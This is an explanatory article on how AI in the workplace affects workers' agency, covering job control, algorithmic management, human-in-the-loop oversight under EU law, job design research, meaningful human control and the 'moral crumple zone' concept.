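# Loss of human agency when AI is used at work: what it means, how it is measured and what rules address it

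## What agency at work is and how AI affects it

Human agency at work is a person's capacity to form intentions about their work, act on them and affect the outcome. Nurses exercise it when they decide which patient to see first, and warehouse workers when they plan their own route along the shelves. Artificial intelligence (AI) can affect this capacity because employers now use it to manage work as well as to support it. Software screens job applicants, allocates shifts, approves or refuses loans and recommends diagnoses. Many employees also hand parts of their own work to AI assistants or to AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf.

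Many people fear that workers and managers lose agency when AI is used at work, but they mean different things by agency. Some mean control over one's own tasks, some mean a human's authority over decisions about people, and others mean workers' collective say over how an employer uses technology. A workplace can lose one of these and keep the others.

### Agency, job control and decision authority

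Definitions of agency differ in what they include. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), writing on the design of AI systems that people can oversee, define it as the capacity of individuals to make informed decisions. This is somewhat incomplete for employment, because a worker can have all the relevant information and make a sound decision that has no effect, a system or a superior having already settled the matter. A workplace definition therefore has to include the worker's effect on the outcome.

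Job control, or job autonomy, is how far a worker decides what to do, how, when and at what pace. Decision authority is the power to settle a question, rather than carry out or explain a decision made by something else. In many traditional occupations, the person who controlled the work also made the decisions that came up in it, but AI can separate job control from decision authority.

A loan officer at a bank that uses automated underwriting, which is software that approves or refuses loan applications, may have high job control because she sets her own hours, chooses which customers to call and runs each meeting as she likes. She may still have no say when the software refuses a loan, which means she has no decision authority over the question her customer cares about most.

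*TechDispatch #2/2025*, a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example of the opposite case, in which content moderators review posts flagged by an automated filter. They make a real decision about whether each post is harmful, but have only seconds to do it. A survey about pace and working hours would reveal few problems at the bank, and a legal right to a human decision would do little for the moderators because they already make the decisions.

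### Algorithmic management and human oversight

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do managers' work, such as assigning tasks, setting schedules, monitoring, rating and disciplining. The term dates from a 2015 study of Uber and Lyft drivers, whose app assigned their jobs and took in their ratings. The practice has since spread to shops, restaurants, warehouses and offices. Even a scheduling program that follows fixed rules can control workers as tightly as one that learns from data, so the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) counts both as automated decision-making.

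Human oversight is any arrangement by which people monitor, correct or stop an AI system. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. For example, a recruiter must confirm each rejection a screening tool proposes. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in, as when software publishes the weekly rota and a supervisor changes it only if something looks wrong.

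Policy documents use these phrases more loosely. The *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) is a checklist by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a group of independent experts set up by the European Commission. It defines a human in the loop as someone who can intervene in every decision cycle. Under this definition, the person need not approve anything. The experts add that in many cases such intervention is neither possible nor desirable. They also describe human in command, which is the ability to oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its social and legal effects, and to decide whether, when and how to use it. In an ordinary workplace, the employer has that power, and workers share it only where a law or an agreement provides for it.

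A person included in the process does not necessarily have authority over it. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a technical means of overriding the system, access to the information required to evaluate its decisions, enough agency to override it when appropriate, and intentions that fit the role, such as a wish to treat the people concerned fairly. The agency condition makes the safeguard depend partly on the overseer's own standing at work. An employee who fears being blamed for overriding a recommendation that later proves correct may accept it, even when she has the technical means to override it.

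Another difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output and discount evidence against it. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act describes it as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a high-risk system. Experiments with radiologists and others have measured its effect. The EDPS regards a process as equivalent to an automated one if the reviewer accepts a result mainly because a machine produced it, regardless of who signs the decision.

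### Assistant, arbiter and manager

How workers experience these arrangements depends on where in a chain of decisions their employer has placed the software. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States about the systems they dealt with every day. Six were physicians and five worked in banks. The researchers placed the other five in a "management domain": two crew members at chain outlets, a recruiting director, a marketing manager and a supply chain analyst. All had used their system regularly for at least three months. The interviews took place at work, lasted about 90 minutes and included a demonstration of the software.

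The researchers then compared the cases by asking who issued the decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences when it went wrong. From this they drew three "agentic roles", a term that describes the software's part in the work, not the worker's own agency.

In the healthcare cases, AI assisted physicians by suggesting diagnoses or marking anomalies on scans. The physicians still made the decisions and were responsible for them. "We make the final call," one radiologist told the interviewers. These physicians mostly wanted help checking the output against their own reasoning, such as a warning that a scan was of poor quality or did not resemble the system's training data. Experts asked for brief signals and less experienced doctors needed fuller explanations, but the systems gave everyone the same display.

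At the banks, AI was an arbiter. It made the consequential decision, and employees had to explain it. One banker said of customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." The bankers often had little explanation to give. A loan officer recalled two applicants in very similar situations, only one of whom got the loan, and he could only apologise. Two branch managers spoke of customers who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. From experience, they could tell that the refusals left out something important, but the software offered few ways to record the circumstances or change the result.

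In the management cases, AI had the role of manager, so its output became the default and anyone who departed from it had to give reasons. One crew member described a weekly visit from someone who checked whether staff were following the scheduling system. Another said they complied for a while after such checks and then went back to doing what they preferred, so the software had less authority in practice than it had formally. Nobody checked whether the recruiting director followed the software. He still had the formal authority to choose a candidate it had not recommended, but "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

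Workers under such systems also had objections that explaining any single decision would not have resolved. One wanted to know why the same colleague was always at the bar. Answering that would have required disclosing the allocation rules and the pattern of assignments over several weeks. The same worker missed the conversations in which staff used to arrange their work with managers and colleagues.

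Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for a situation in which a worker must answer for an outcome that an AI system decided. They found it most clearly at the banks, while the physicians had both authority and accountability. Lee and colleagues recommend giving loan officers better explanations, including what a customer could change to get a different answer, and letting them add missing circumstances and reopen a case. Better explanations would improve conversations with customers, but the AI system would still make the decision. Only letting loan officers reopen cases with added information would reduce the asymmetry, because it would return some authority to them.

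When a loan is "decided by AI", the branch's authority may have passed to head office or a software supplier as much as to a machine, because the bank chooses its underwriting software and can choose what risks it will accept. The loan officer's position is the same either way, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to know whom to hold responsible.

The researchers acknowledge the limits of their small sample. Sixteen interviews can show that an arrangement exists and how it works, but not how common it is. Role and domain also coincide almost completely in the sample, because the assistants are in medicine and the arbiters are in banking. The bankers' complaints could therefore come from the arbiter role, the nature of lending, or both. A second researcher independently coded part of the interviews and agreed closely with the first (Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement),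 but this checked only the basic codes. The three roles came out of later comparison and discussion within the team. All the participants worked in the United States, and the researchers did not interview the customers, the software designers or the executives who chose the systems. The roles are best treated as a vocabulary for describing workplaces, and would need testing in larger and more varied samples.

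### Who can lose agency

The High-Level Expert Group on AI distinguishes the end-user of a system, who may be a professional, from its subjects, the people whom its outputs affect. Workers can be either. A physician who uses a diagnostic tool is an end-user. She could lose her own judgement if she comes to rely on the tool too heavily, or her discretion if the hospital begins to treat the tool's suggestions as instructions. A job applicant whom screening software rejects is a subject and may never see the system at all. He loses the chance to put his case to somebody who could change the result. A crew member who receives her shifts from a program falls between the two, because she works with its output daily and it also decides when she works.

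The manager or official who signs off the decision can lose agency too. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Client advisers had the right to override it, but according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, insufficient training and no clear guidelines on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An adviser in such an office was formally in charge of a classification that she could hardly change. Jobseekers lost agency as well, since persuading the adviser was of little use. Lee and colleagues point to similar findings by Furkan Özdemir and colleagues (2026) on frontline supervisors, who are responsible for algorithmic decisions that they can neither fully understand nor contest.

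One person's loss of agency may be another's gain. The supply chain analyst in the interview study complained about colleagues who ignored the system, because a single deviation disrupted the work of everyone who depended on the plan. Software that others follow gives the people who coordinate a workflow more influence over it, but the people it directs can end up following instructions from a system they had no part in shaping. A finding that AI has raised or lowered "human agency" in a firm is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose agency the researchers examined.

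### How the concern entered AI policy

Human agency became a standard heading in European AI policy through the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The Commission set up the group in June 2018. The group published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. "Human agency and oversight" is the first of the text's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. According to the Commission's summary, AI systems "should empower human beings, allowing them to make informed decisions", and people need proper mechanisms for overseeing them. The requirement therefore covers both what a person can do with a system and whether someone can restrain it, although one is possible without the other.

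The 2020 checklist turned the requirement into questions for organisations to ask themselves. Under human agency, the High-Level Expert Group on AI asks whether end-users might rely on a system too much and whether it might interfere with their decisions in unintended ways. The questions about employment come later, under societal and environmental well-being, and cover whether the organisation informed and consulted the affected workers and their representatives in advance and whether the system might de-skill the workforce. So from the start, the policy language of agency referred mainly to individuals who use or supervise AI, while workers' collective say came under another heading. The checklist was also voluntary for employers.

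Part of this language then passed into law. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, traces it to two recitals of the AI Act, the introductory paragraphs that state a law's reasons. Recital 7 refers to the expert group's guidelines, and recital 27 repeats their requirement of human agency and oversight, with AI as a tool that serves people. The operative text is narrower. Under Article 14, the people an organisation assigns to oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor its operation and remain aware of automation bias. The article does not give decision authority to employees whom the system manages and who have no oversight task.

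Wider surveys of AI risk also cover this concern. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which compiles risks from published frameworks, has a category for loss of human agency and autonomy, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 discusses human autonomy.

### Four views of the loss

People who worry about agency at work disagree about what is being lost, and therefore about the remedy. Some think of agency as control over one's own work. They see the loss as workers having less discretion over tasks, methods and pace, and they want jobs and software designed to preserve that discretion. Others hold that a human must decide about people. For them, agency is lost when a worker is dismissed, rated or refused something and nobody with authority has properly considered the decision, so they favour human oversight and a right to human review. People who take a collective view, common among trade unions,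 object to employers' power to introduce and configure these systems alone. They want consultation, bargaining and codetermination (a legal right of worker representatives to agree to or block certain management decisions). A more hopeful view is that AI can give workers more agency by relieving them of drudgery and widening what they can do. On this view, agency is lost when employers withhold tools or impose them against workers' wishes, and the remedy is access, training and a choice about which tasks to hand over.

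## The view that agency is control over one's own work

Many work psychologists and job designers hold that people lose agency when they have less discretion over the methods, timing and pace of their work. A rigid manual, a scheduling program or a supervisor with a stopwatch can cause this loss.

The case for this view is that discretion affects people's motivation and health, and researchers had gathered evidence of this long before employers used AI. Two of the main theories date from the 1970s, when American employers were worried about productivity and workers' alienation from their jobs.

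### Autonomy and motivation

In *Motivation through the Design of Work*, Hackman and Oldham (1976) asked what makes people want to do a job well for its own sake. Their job characteristics model describes jobs by five features. Skill variety is the range of abilities a job requires, task identity is the extent to which a worker completes a whole piece of work, and task significance is the work's effect on other people. Feedback is the information workers get about their performance from doing the job. Autonomy is the degree to which a job gives someone "substantial freedom, independence, and discretion" in scheduling the work and choosing the procedures.

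Each feature contributes to one of three psychological states. Variety, identity and significance make work feel meaningful, and feedback tells people how well they are doing. Autonomy makes them feel responsible for the result, because the result depends more on their own decisions than on a superior's instructions. Hackman and Oldham expected motivation to be highest when a worker experiences all three states. A warehouse picker who follows a route set by software may know exactly how fast she was but not feel responsible for the result.

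They combined the five features into a motivating potential score (MPS):

MPS = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

The first three are averaged, so strength in one can offset weakness in another. Autonomy multiplies the rest, so a job with almost no autonomy scores very low however varied or important the work is.

*The Job Diagnostic Survey* (Hackman and Oldham, 1974) measures each feature on a scale from 1 to 7, so the score can range from 1 to 343. Suppose a home-care worker arranges her own visits and rates her job 4 for skill variety, 5 for task identity, 6 for task significance, 5 for autonomy and 5 for feedback. Her employer then introduces software that sets the order and time of every visit. Her rating for autonomy falls to 3 rather than 1 because she still decides how to care for each client.

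| | Average of the first three | Autonomy | Feedback | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She arranges her own visits | 5 | 5 | 5 | 125 |
| Software arranges them | 5 | 3 | 5 | 75 |
| Software arranges them and feedback improves | 5 | 3 | 6 | 90 |

The score falls by 40 per cent. If skill variety had dropped by two points instead, the score would have been about 108, a fall of 13 per cent. Raising feedback to the maximum of 7 would make up for some of the lost autonomy, but would bring the score only to 105. The ratings in this example are invented. In the 1974 report, supervisors' ratings of real jobs gave an average score of 134, and outside observers' ratings gave 100.

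Hackman and Oldham tested the model on 658 employees in 62 jobs at seven organisations. Autonomy correlated at 0.51 with satisfaction with personal growth, but only at 0.19 with managers' ratings of performance. The first figure may be too high, because employees described both their jobs and their satisfaction in the same questionnaire. Later research supported the five features but not the multiplication, so the 40 per cent in the example is the formula's result and not an estimate of how much motivation the worker would lose.

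People also differ in how much they want a demanding job. Hackman and Oldham expected autonomy to matter most to those with a strong desire for personal growth, and thought others might find an enriched job uncomfortable. Some home-care workers might be glad to have software plan their day.

### Demands, discretion and strain

In *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain*, Karasek (1979) studied how work affects mental health. His demand-control model assumes that heavy demands give people energy to act. Workers with enough discretion can use that energy to deal with the demands, for example by changing the order of their tasks. In workers without enough discretion, the energy remains as mental strain. In the model's simplest form, strain is the amount by which demands exceed "decision latitude", which combines a worker's control over tasks with the chance to use skills.

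The model distinguishes four kinds of job:

| | Low demands | High demands |
|---|---|---|
| Low decision latitude | Passive | High strain |
| High decision latitude | Low strain | Active |

Karasek expected active jobs to help people learn and passive jobs to make them less active and worse at solving problems. Software could do harm by raising the pace and dictating the method, which moves a job towards high strain. It could also take over the difficult decisions and leave a person to watch a screen, which may make the job passive.

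He tested the model with national surveys from the United States and Sweden. Among American men, the estimated share with severe symptoms of depression rose from 17 per cent in the tenth of workers with the least job strain to 43 per cent in the tenth with the most. In Sweden it rose from 11 to 30 per cent. The Swedish researchers had interviewed the same people in 1968 and 1974, and men whose job strain had fallen reported fewer symptoms the second time. This makes it harder to argue that the link exists only because anxious or unhappy people end up in worse jobs.

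The analysis left out women because housework complicated the link between their jobs and their mental health. *Occupational stress among health care workers*, a later survey of hospital and nursing home employees in New Jersey, found more strain and burnout in jobs with high workloads and little latitude, even after controlling for sex, age and education. Only 289 of the 771 employees returned the questionnaire.

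Karasek found "only moderate evidence" that demands and low decision latitude do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. This is a problem for the exact form of the model, but less so for the argument about agency, because workers with more latitude had fewer symptoms at every level of demands. He concluded that constraints on decisions cause more strain than the decisions themselves. If he is right, employers who use AI to relieve staff of decisions may be removing something that protects them from strain. However, Karasek also saw signs that symptoms level off or rise again among people who already have a great deal of latitude.

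### Autonomy as a basic need

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, gives a more general reason to care about discretion. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises the theory's central claim that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness (connection with others). People whose work meets these needs are more likely to find the work itself motivating. If autonomy is such a need, an employer cannot fully make up for its loss with higher pay or easier tasks.

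However, autonomy in this theory means acting willingly, for reasons one accepts, which can differ from having many choices. A nurse who follows a strict checklist because she agrees with its purpose may act autonomously with little discretion over her methods, while a worker with plenty of discretion may feel pressured all day. The theory therefore supports giving people a say in their work, but it does not show that every reduction in discretion harms them.

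### Why technology does not fix the quality of a job

Parker and Grote (2020) argue in *Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond* that the effects of technology on jobs are "not deterministic", because they also depend on managers' choices, workers' skills and how an organisation divides up its work. In their view, software that schedules or directs work does not have to make jobs worse, even if discretion is valuable.

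Parker and Grote's clearest example is a 1990 study by Toby Wall and colleagues of advanced manufacturing machines. Under "specialist control", operators only monitored the machines and specialists handled any problems, while under "operator control" the operators were free to deal with problems themselves. Operator control gave better performance and higher well-being, especially where the process was unpredictable. Parker and Grote explain that people close to a problem can deal with it without first referring it up the hierarchy.

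The same reasoning applies to scheduling software in a shop. A manager could let the program issue a fixed rota and require approval for every swap. Or the program could forecast how many people each shift needs, let the staff divide the shifts among themselves and warn them if one is short. The forecast would be the same in both cases, but only the second would leave room for the conversations that a crew member interviewed by Lee and colleagues missed. Parker and Grote note that many scholars expect technology to increase autonomy in this way, by giving more people the information they need to make decisions locally.

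Parker and Grote also count the features of the technology itself among the things that shape a job, so the technology is not neutral. If a supplier's software gives staff no way to swap shifts, even a well-meaning manager cannot add that option, so the employer's choice begins when it buys the software.

### Redesigning the job along with the tool

On this view, the remedy is to design the job and the technology together, a principle known as joint optimisation. Parker and Grote object to the common approach of choosing a system and then training employees to adapt to it. Before buying a system, an employer who followed their advice would settle which decisions workers should keep and which problems they should be able to fix themselves. The employer could then check whether the job had changed as intended. Hackman and Oldham designed their survey for this kind of comparison, including cases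 where a change in technology had altered the work.

People who oversee AI need well-designed jobs too. Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises, each with 41 student answers. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases. They also wanted a clear role, some insight into how the system graded and contact with other reviewers. An employer could meet several of these wishes by letting reviewers choose which cases to examine closely. However, a short exercise with small groups cannot show whether reviewers would stay satisfied with such a job or catch more errors.

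One reason for employers to choose the design that gives workers more discretion, according to Parker and Grote, is that projects that ignore social and organisational factors are more likely to fail. Karasek adds that employers could increase latitude without reducing workloads, and so might improve mental health without lowering output. These are good reasons where work is unpredictable and local knowledge is valuable, but they are weaker where work is routine, since the 1990 study found that operator control helped most in unpredictable processes. An employer with a stable process may gain little from giving workers discretion, and may have bought the software to get tighter control.

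### Can workers feel autonomous while software steers them?

One objection to defining agency as only a feeling of autonomy is that workers may lose discretion without noticing, and by that definition they would have lost no agency. For example, a delivery driver may feel free because she can accept or decline any job an app shows her, without knowing which jobs it never showed her.

Defenders can reply that discretion is a feature of the job, whatever the worker feels about it. Hackman and Oldham tried to separate descriptions of a job from feelings about it, and asked supervisors and outside observers, as well as employees, to rate jobs. Employees and observers largely agreed on which jobs had more autonomy, but employees rated autonomy at 4.75 out of 7 on average and observers at 3.84. Hackman and Oldham therefore advised researchers to get ratings from at least two sources. Karasek found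 similar results when he replaced Swedish workers' own reports with expert ratings. However, those experts rated the education that each occupation required, which measures the use of skills better than it measures freedom over methods or pace.

Ratings by outside observers are only a partial answer when software shapes a worker's choices. An observer who sits beside the driver for two hours sees the same list of jobs as she does. To find out what the app withheld, someone would have to examine its rules and records. The view can meet the objection only if discretion covers both the options a system leaves out and the choice among those it displays.

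### Discretion that an employer can take back

A more serious objection is that an employer can take a well-designed job away without explanation. Staff who divide up their own shifts can lose that freedom when a manager changes a setting in the software. The home-care worker's score of 125 does not reflect these risks. It would be the same whether her employer could dismiss her without giving a reason or had to justify the decision and hear her reply.

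Some work designers have looked beyond workers' control over their own tasks. Karasek wanted workers to have more influence on the organisation's decisions as well. The questions he grouped under "decision latitude" included whether workers took part in decisions. Parker and Grote say that improvements inside organisations need support from public policy.

Karasek studied individual jobs and left aside the effects of the wider organisation. An employer that voluntarily gives workers influence over their work can also withdraw it. Good work design gives workers discretion, but no right to keep it or to an explanation when they lose it. Supporters of human review and supporters of collective bargaining both want to add such rights, but they disagree about who should hold them.

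## The view that a human must decide about people

Many data protection lawyers, ethicists and legislators hold that a person should make decisions on hiring, discipline and dismissal. They expect that person to understand the case, listen to the worker and answer for the result. On this view, a worker with little control over her tasks still has an important kind of agency if her employer must consider what she says before dismissing her. She has this right to be heard as an individual, however well or badly her employer designs her job.

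The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* traces the idea that a human must decide about people to a French law of 1978, which banned sole reliance on automated profiling in certain decisions about human conduct. The European Union later adopted a version of the rule, and the institute argues that the right to a human decision is becoming a human right.

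Suppose a warehouse gives each picker a weekly productivity score, and software recommends dismissing anyone whose score stays below a threshold for a month. One picker's score is low because her scanner kept failing. A manager must confirm her dismissal. People who believe a human must decide want the manager to find out about the scanner, talk to the picker and take responsibility for what happens to her.

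People who hold this view cite dignity, accuracy, accountability and contestability, often without distinguishing between them. Each reason requires the manager to do something different. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine purposes that a human in the loop might serve and criticizes lawmakers for rarely specifying which they intend. Without a stated purpose, nobody can tell whether adding a person has worked.

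### Dignity and accuracy

The dignity argument is that whoever decides a person's fate should be able to grasp what the decision means to that person. A review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss new work, argues that people facing courts and public agencies should be able to plead with someone who can understand, from human experience, what it is like to go to prison or lose benefits. A picker could make the same argument about losing her wages, although a private employer does not have all the duties of a court. *Just Strict Liability*, an article on the law of compensation for injuries, claims more broadly that handing such dealings with people over to machines can wrong them even when it is efficient and low in risk, because it treats them as unworthy of human care.

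Dignity therefore requires that workers get a hearing before the decision, from someone with the power to make it. An assistant who types the picker's explanation into the software to get a new score does not meet this standard, and neither does a manager who reads out the result in a two-minute meeting. Human decisions can also be disrespectful, and some workers might prefer a program to a manager who dislikes them.

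Hearings lead to more mistakes if managers judge less accurately than the software. An employer can limit these mistakes by letting managers cancel a recommended dismissal after a hearing but never start one. Their mistakes would then consist of keeping people whom the employer had good grounds to dismiss. This does not work for hiring, where giving the job to one applicant means refusing it to another.

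Some supporters argue that human review makes decisions more accurate because a person can see what the data omit. Crootof and colleagues distinguish three kinds of correction, any of which could apply in the warehouse. The score may be wrong because of the scanner. It may be right about the picker's speed but leave out that she spent the month training a new colleague. Or it may reflect the data accurately but still put a group, such as pregnant workers, at an unacceptable disadvantage.

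One case cited as a warning is a system at Michigan's unemployment agency that accused people of benefit fraud and took money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. This was not an experiment, and the reviewed cases may have differed from the others. Reviewers also let through many false accusations.

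To improve accuracy, a reviewer must be capable and have time and some information that the software lacks, such as the scanner's repair record, but doesn't have to meet the picker. People also make errors. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which juvenile court judges gave harsher sentences in the week after the local university unexpectedly lost a football game. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, report that adding a person increased the uptake of automated decisions but made them less accurate. Anyone who defends human review only because it improves accuracy would have to give it up wherever the software is more accurate alone.

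### Accountability and contestability

The accountability argument is that someone must answer for a dismissal, and software cannot be ashamed, apologise or pay damages. The person held responsible must be identifiable and have enough knowledge and authority for the blame to be fair. That person need not examine every case. A director who chose the score, set the threshold and knew the weaknesses of both can answer for all the dismissals that follow. The bankers interviewed by Lee and colleagues, by contrast, had to account to customers for refusals they could not change.

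Contestability means that the picker can get the decision changed by persuading someone. She has to know the reasons for the decision, and someone with the power to reverse it has to consider her reply. That person would need to step in only when a worker asks, so the employer could leave uncontested cases to the software.

If company rules oblige the manager to follow the score, the picker may get a respectful hearing but no real chance of changing the result. An appeals officer, by contrast, might reinstate her on written evidence without meeting her. People are well suited to hearing appeals because they can bend a rule in a case its makers did not foresee. They can also explain their decisions, although Crootof and colleagues note that scholars dispute how far such explanations are rationalisations after the fact.

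### Meaningful human control

A manager can confirm a dismissal without having much control over it. Philosophers have studied this problem mainly for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners and diplomats agreed that such weapons should remain under "meaningful human control", but they had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out what such control requires. They point out that someone can be "in the loop" and only press a button when a light goes on. They start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia may see good reasons to act but be unable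 to respond to them. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory to processes that include machines, and derive two necessary conditions for control.

They call one of these conditions tracking. The system, meaning the people and software together, must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If those reasons or facts had been different in a way that matters, the system would have behaved differently. Good results are not enough to show that a system meets this condition. They describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow. It labeled its pictures correctly but would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf.

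The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold her responsible for its effects. The condition is not met if this understanding is split between people. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

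Both conditions can be applied to the warehouse. Suppose the company's accepted reason for dismissal is persistently poor work without a good excuse. The test for tracking is to compare the picker with a colleague who has the same score and a working scanner but makes little effort. If the manager would sign both dismissals, the process does not track the company's reason, even if most of the people it selects do work poorly. The manager can correct this by asking what caused a low score and acting on the answer, because the condition applies to the whole process, not just the software.

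The analyst who built the score may know that it does not account for equipment faults but regard dismissals as the manager's business. If the manager accepts responsibility but has no way of knowing about this omission, the process fails the tracing condition, even with her signature. Training her on what the score leaves out might fix this.

Meaningful control in this sense does not require a person to approve each case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can exercise control in advance and from a distance, by choosing when and how to use a system. Control also does not make a decision fair. On their account, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it and therefore to blame. A manager who set the threshold to get rid of older staff would also be in control. The definition does not specify whose reasons the process should track. If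 the only reason that counts is the employer's wish to cut the payroll by a tenth, a crude score may track it well.

### The moral crumple zone

Putting a human in charge of a decision can also harm that human. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person closest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

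One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and the reading they used instead was misleading. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters. News coverage nevertheless focused on human error.

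Elish finds a similar pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. Two of them had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, where pilots monitor more than they fly. American news reports focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the sensors, which Airbus already knew were prone to icing and had begun to replace.

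If a tribunal found a dismissal from the warehouse unfair, the company might blame the manager for not using her judgement, although it had given her two minutes per case and no repair records. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, the Social Science Research Council's overview of American legislation, applies Elish's idea to workers in this position. It raises the questions of whether they have the training to interpret a system's results, what pressure they are under to accept them and whether they have the right to refuse.

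Elish studied whom the public blamed after famous accidents, not legal liability or employment, and she does not claim that every automated system has a moral crumple zone. For example, when the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault by the time those accidents became public. Dismissals seldom make the news, so a manager is more likely to be blamed by her employer or a tribunal than by the press, and Elish's cases cannot show how often that happens.

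Defenders of human decisions can reply that the people in these cases lacked real control, which is a reason to give it to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider it unfair to hold people responsible unless they had the knowledge and opportunity to act. If an operator lacked these through no fault of her own, responsibility may pass back to those who designed, built or maintained the system. They also want tracing to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm, as well as to identify someone to blame afterwards. Operators keep some responsibility because they ought to check whether a system allows them to do their duty, so a manager who has known for a year that she cannot check the scores, and has kept signing, bears some of the blame.

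*Humans Outside the Loop*, an article on liability for AI products, proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it. That would protect the manager from legal claims, but would not by itself give her more control over dismissals.

The defenders' reply is convincing, but it requires much more than a manager's signature. Employers would have to give the manager the repair records, time to read them and the power to refuse a dismissal without being punished for it. This would reduce the savings that led many employers to buy the software.

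### The person judged

The debate about crumple zones is mostly about the person who operates the system. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that research on human oversight usually has the same focus and so neglects the person whose future is at stake. Ji thinks this person needs room to understand, question and reshape the decision, even when the judge, caseworker or recruiter exercises sound judgement with AI support.

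The operator's agency can change independently of the agency of the person being judged. If the company gives the manager complete discretion, her agency grows, but the picker may become dependent on her goodwill. If the company lets the picker see her own data, correct mistakes and bring a colleague to the meeting, the picker gains agency while the manager's powers stay the same. The manager could satisfy both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions by studying the repair records, without speaking to the picker.

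Research on recourse examines how people can reverse an unfavourable automated decision, for example by learning what they would have to change. Ji's related objection is that this research usually takes the goal as given. A picker who learns that she must work 8 per cent faster knows how to keep her job, but has no way to argue that speed should count for less.

Ji's argument is philosophical and mainly concerns choices that shape a life, such as a career. The charge that the person judged is neglected fits research on reviewers better than the general case for human decisions, which includes that person's dignity and ability to contest the decision. But accuracy and accountability are easier to build into a procedure. An employer can count errors and collect signatures, while it is much harder to record whether someone had a fair hearing.

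In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that this right in EU data protection law has failed on every count, from accuracy to dignity. He proposes human involvement "before, after, and above the loop" instead of a general right to a human in the loop. In the warehouse, people might decide in advance what the score should measure, hear appeals afterwards and supervise the results across the whole workforce. This could address the arguments from accuracy, accountability and contestability, which don't require a person to approve every dismissal. It would not satisfy people who think dignity requires a hearing before the decision, and they have the strongest reason to keep a human in the loop.

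An individual right also does little to change how the software scores workers. A picker who wins her appeal gets her job back, but the software will keep recommending dismissal for people with faulty scanners until someone changes what it measures. Those who take a collective view of agency want the workforce to have a say in what it measures.

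## The view that agency is workers' collective power

Many trade unionists, labour sociologists and political philosophers think workers lose agency before the software makes any decision, when an employer chooses the system, sets its targets and decides which data it will collect. On this view, the warehouse picker lost agency when managers decided to judge her by a speed score that ignored faulty scanners. Letting her plan her own route or giving her a fair appeal would leave the score in place. They think she can change it only together with her colleagues, because it applies to all of them and an employer can easily ignore or replace one person who objects.

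### From Braverman to algorithmic control

The sociologists' argument comes from labour process theory, a Marxist tradition that studies who controls work and how. Employers pay for workers' time, but a contract cannot fix in advance how much work each person will do, so managers look for ways to control workers' effort.

Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith and pipefitter, founded the modern version of the theory with *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers separate the planning of work (conception) from the doing of it (execution). A skilled metalworker decides how to make a part and then makes it. Under the "scientific management" that Frederick Winslow Taylor promoted in the early twentieth century, managers did the planning and gave workers simple tasks. These workers need less skill, so employers can pay them less and replace them more easily. If Braverman was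 right, managers made many jobs narrow on purpose, and advice alone will not get them to improve those jobs.

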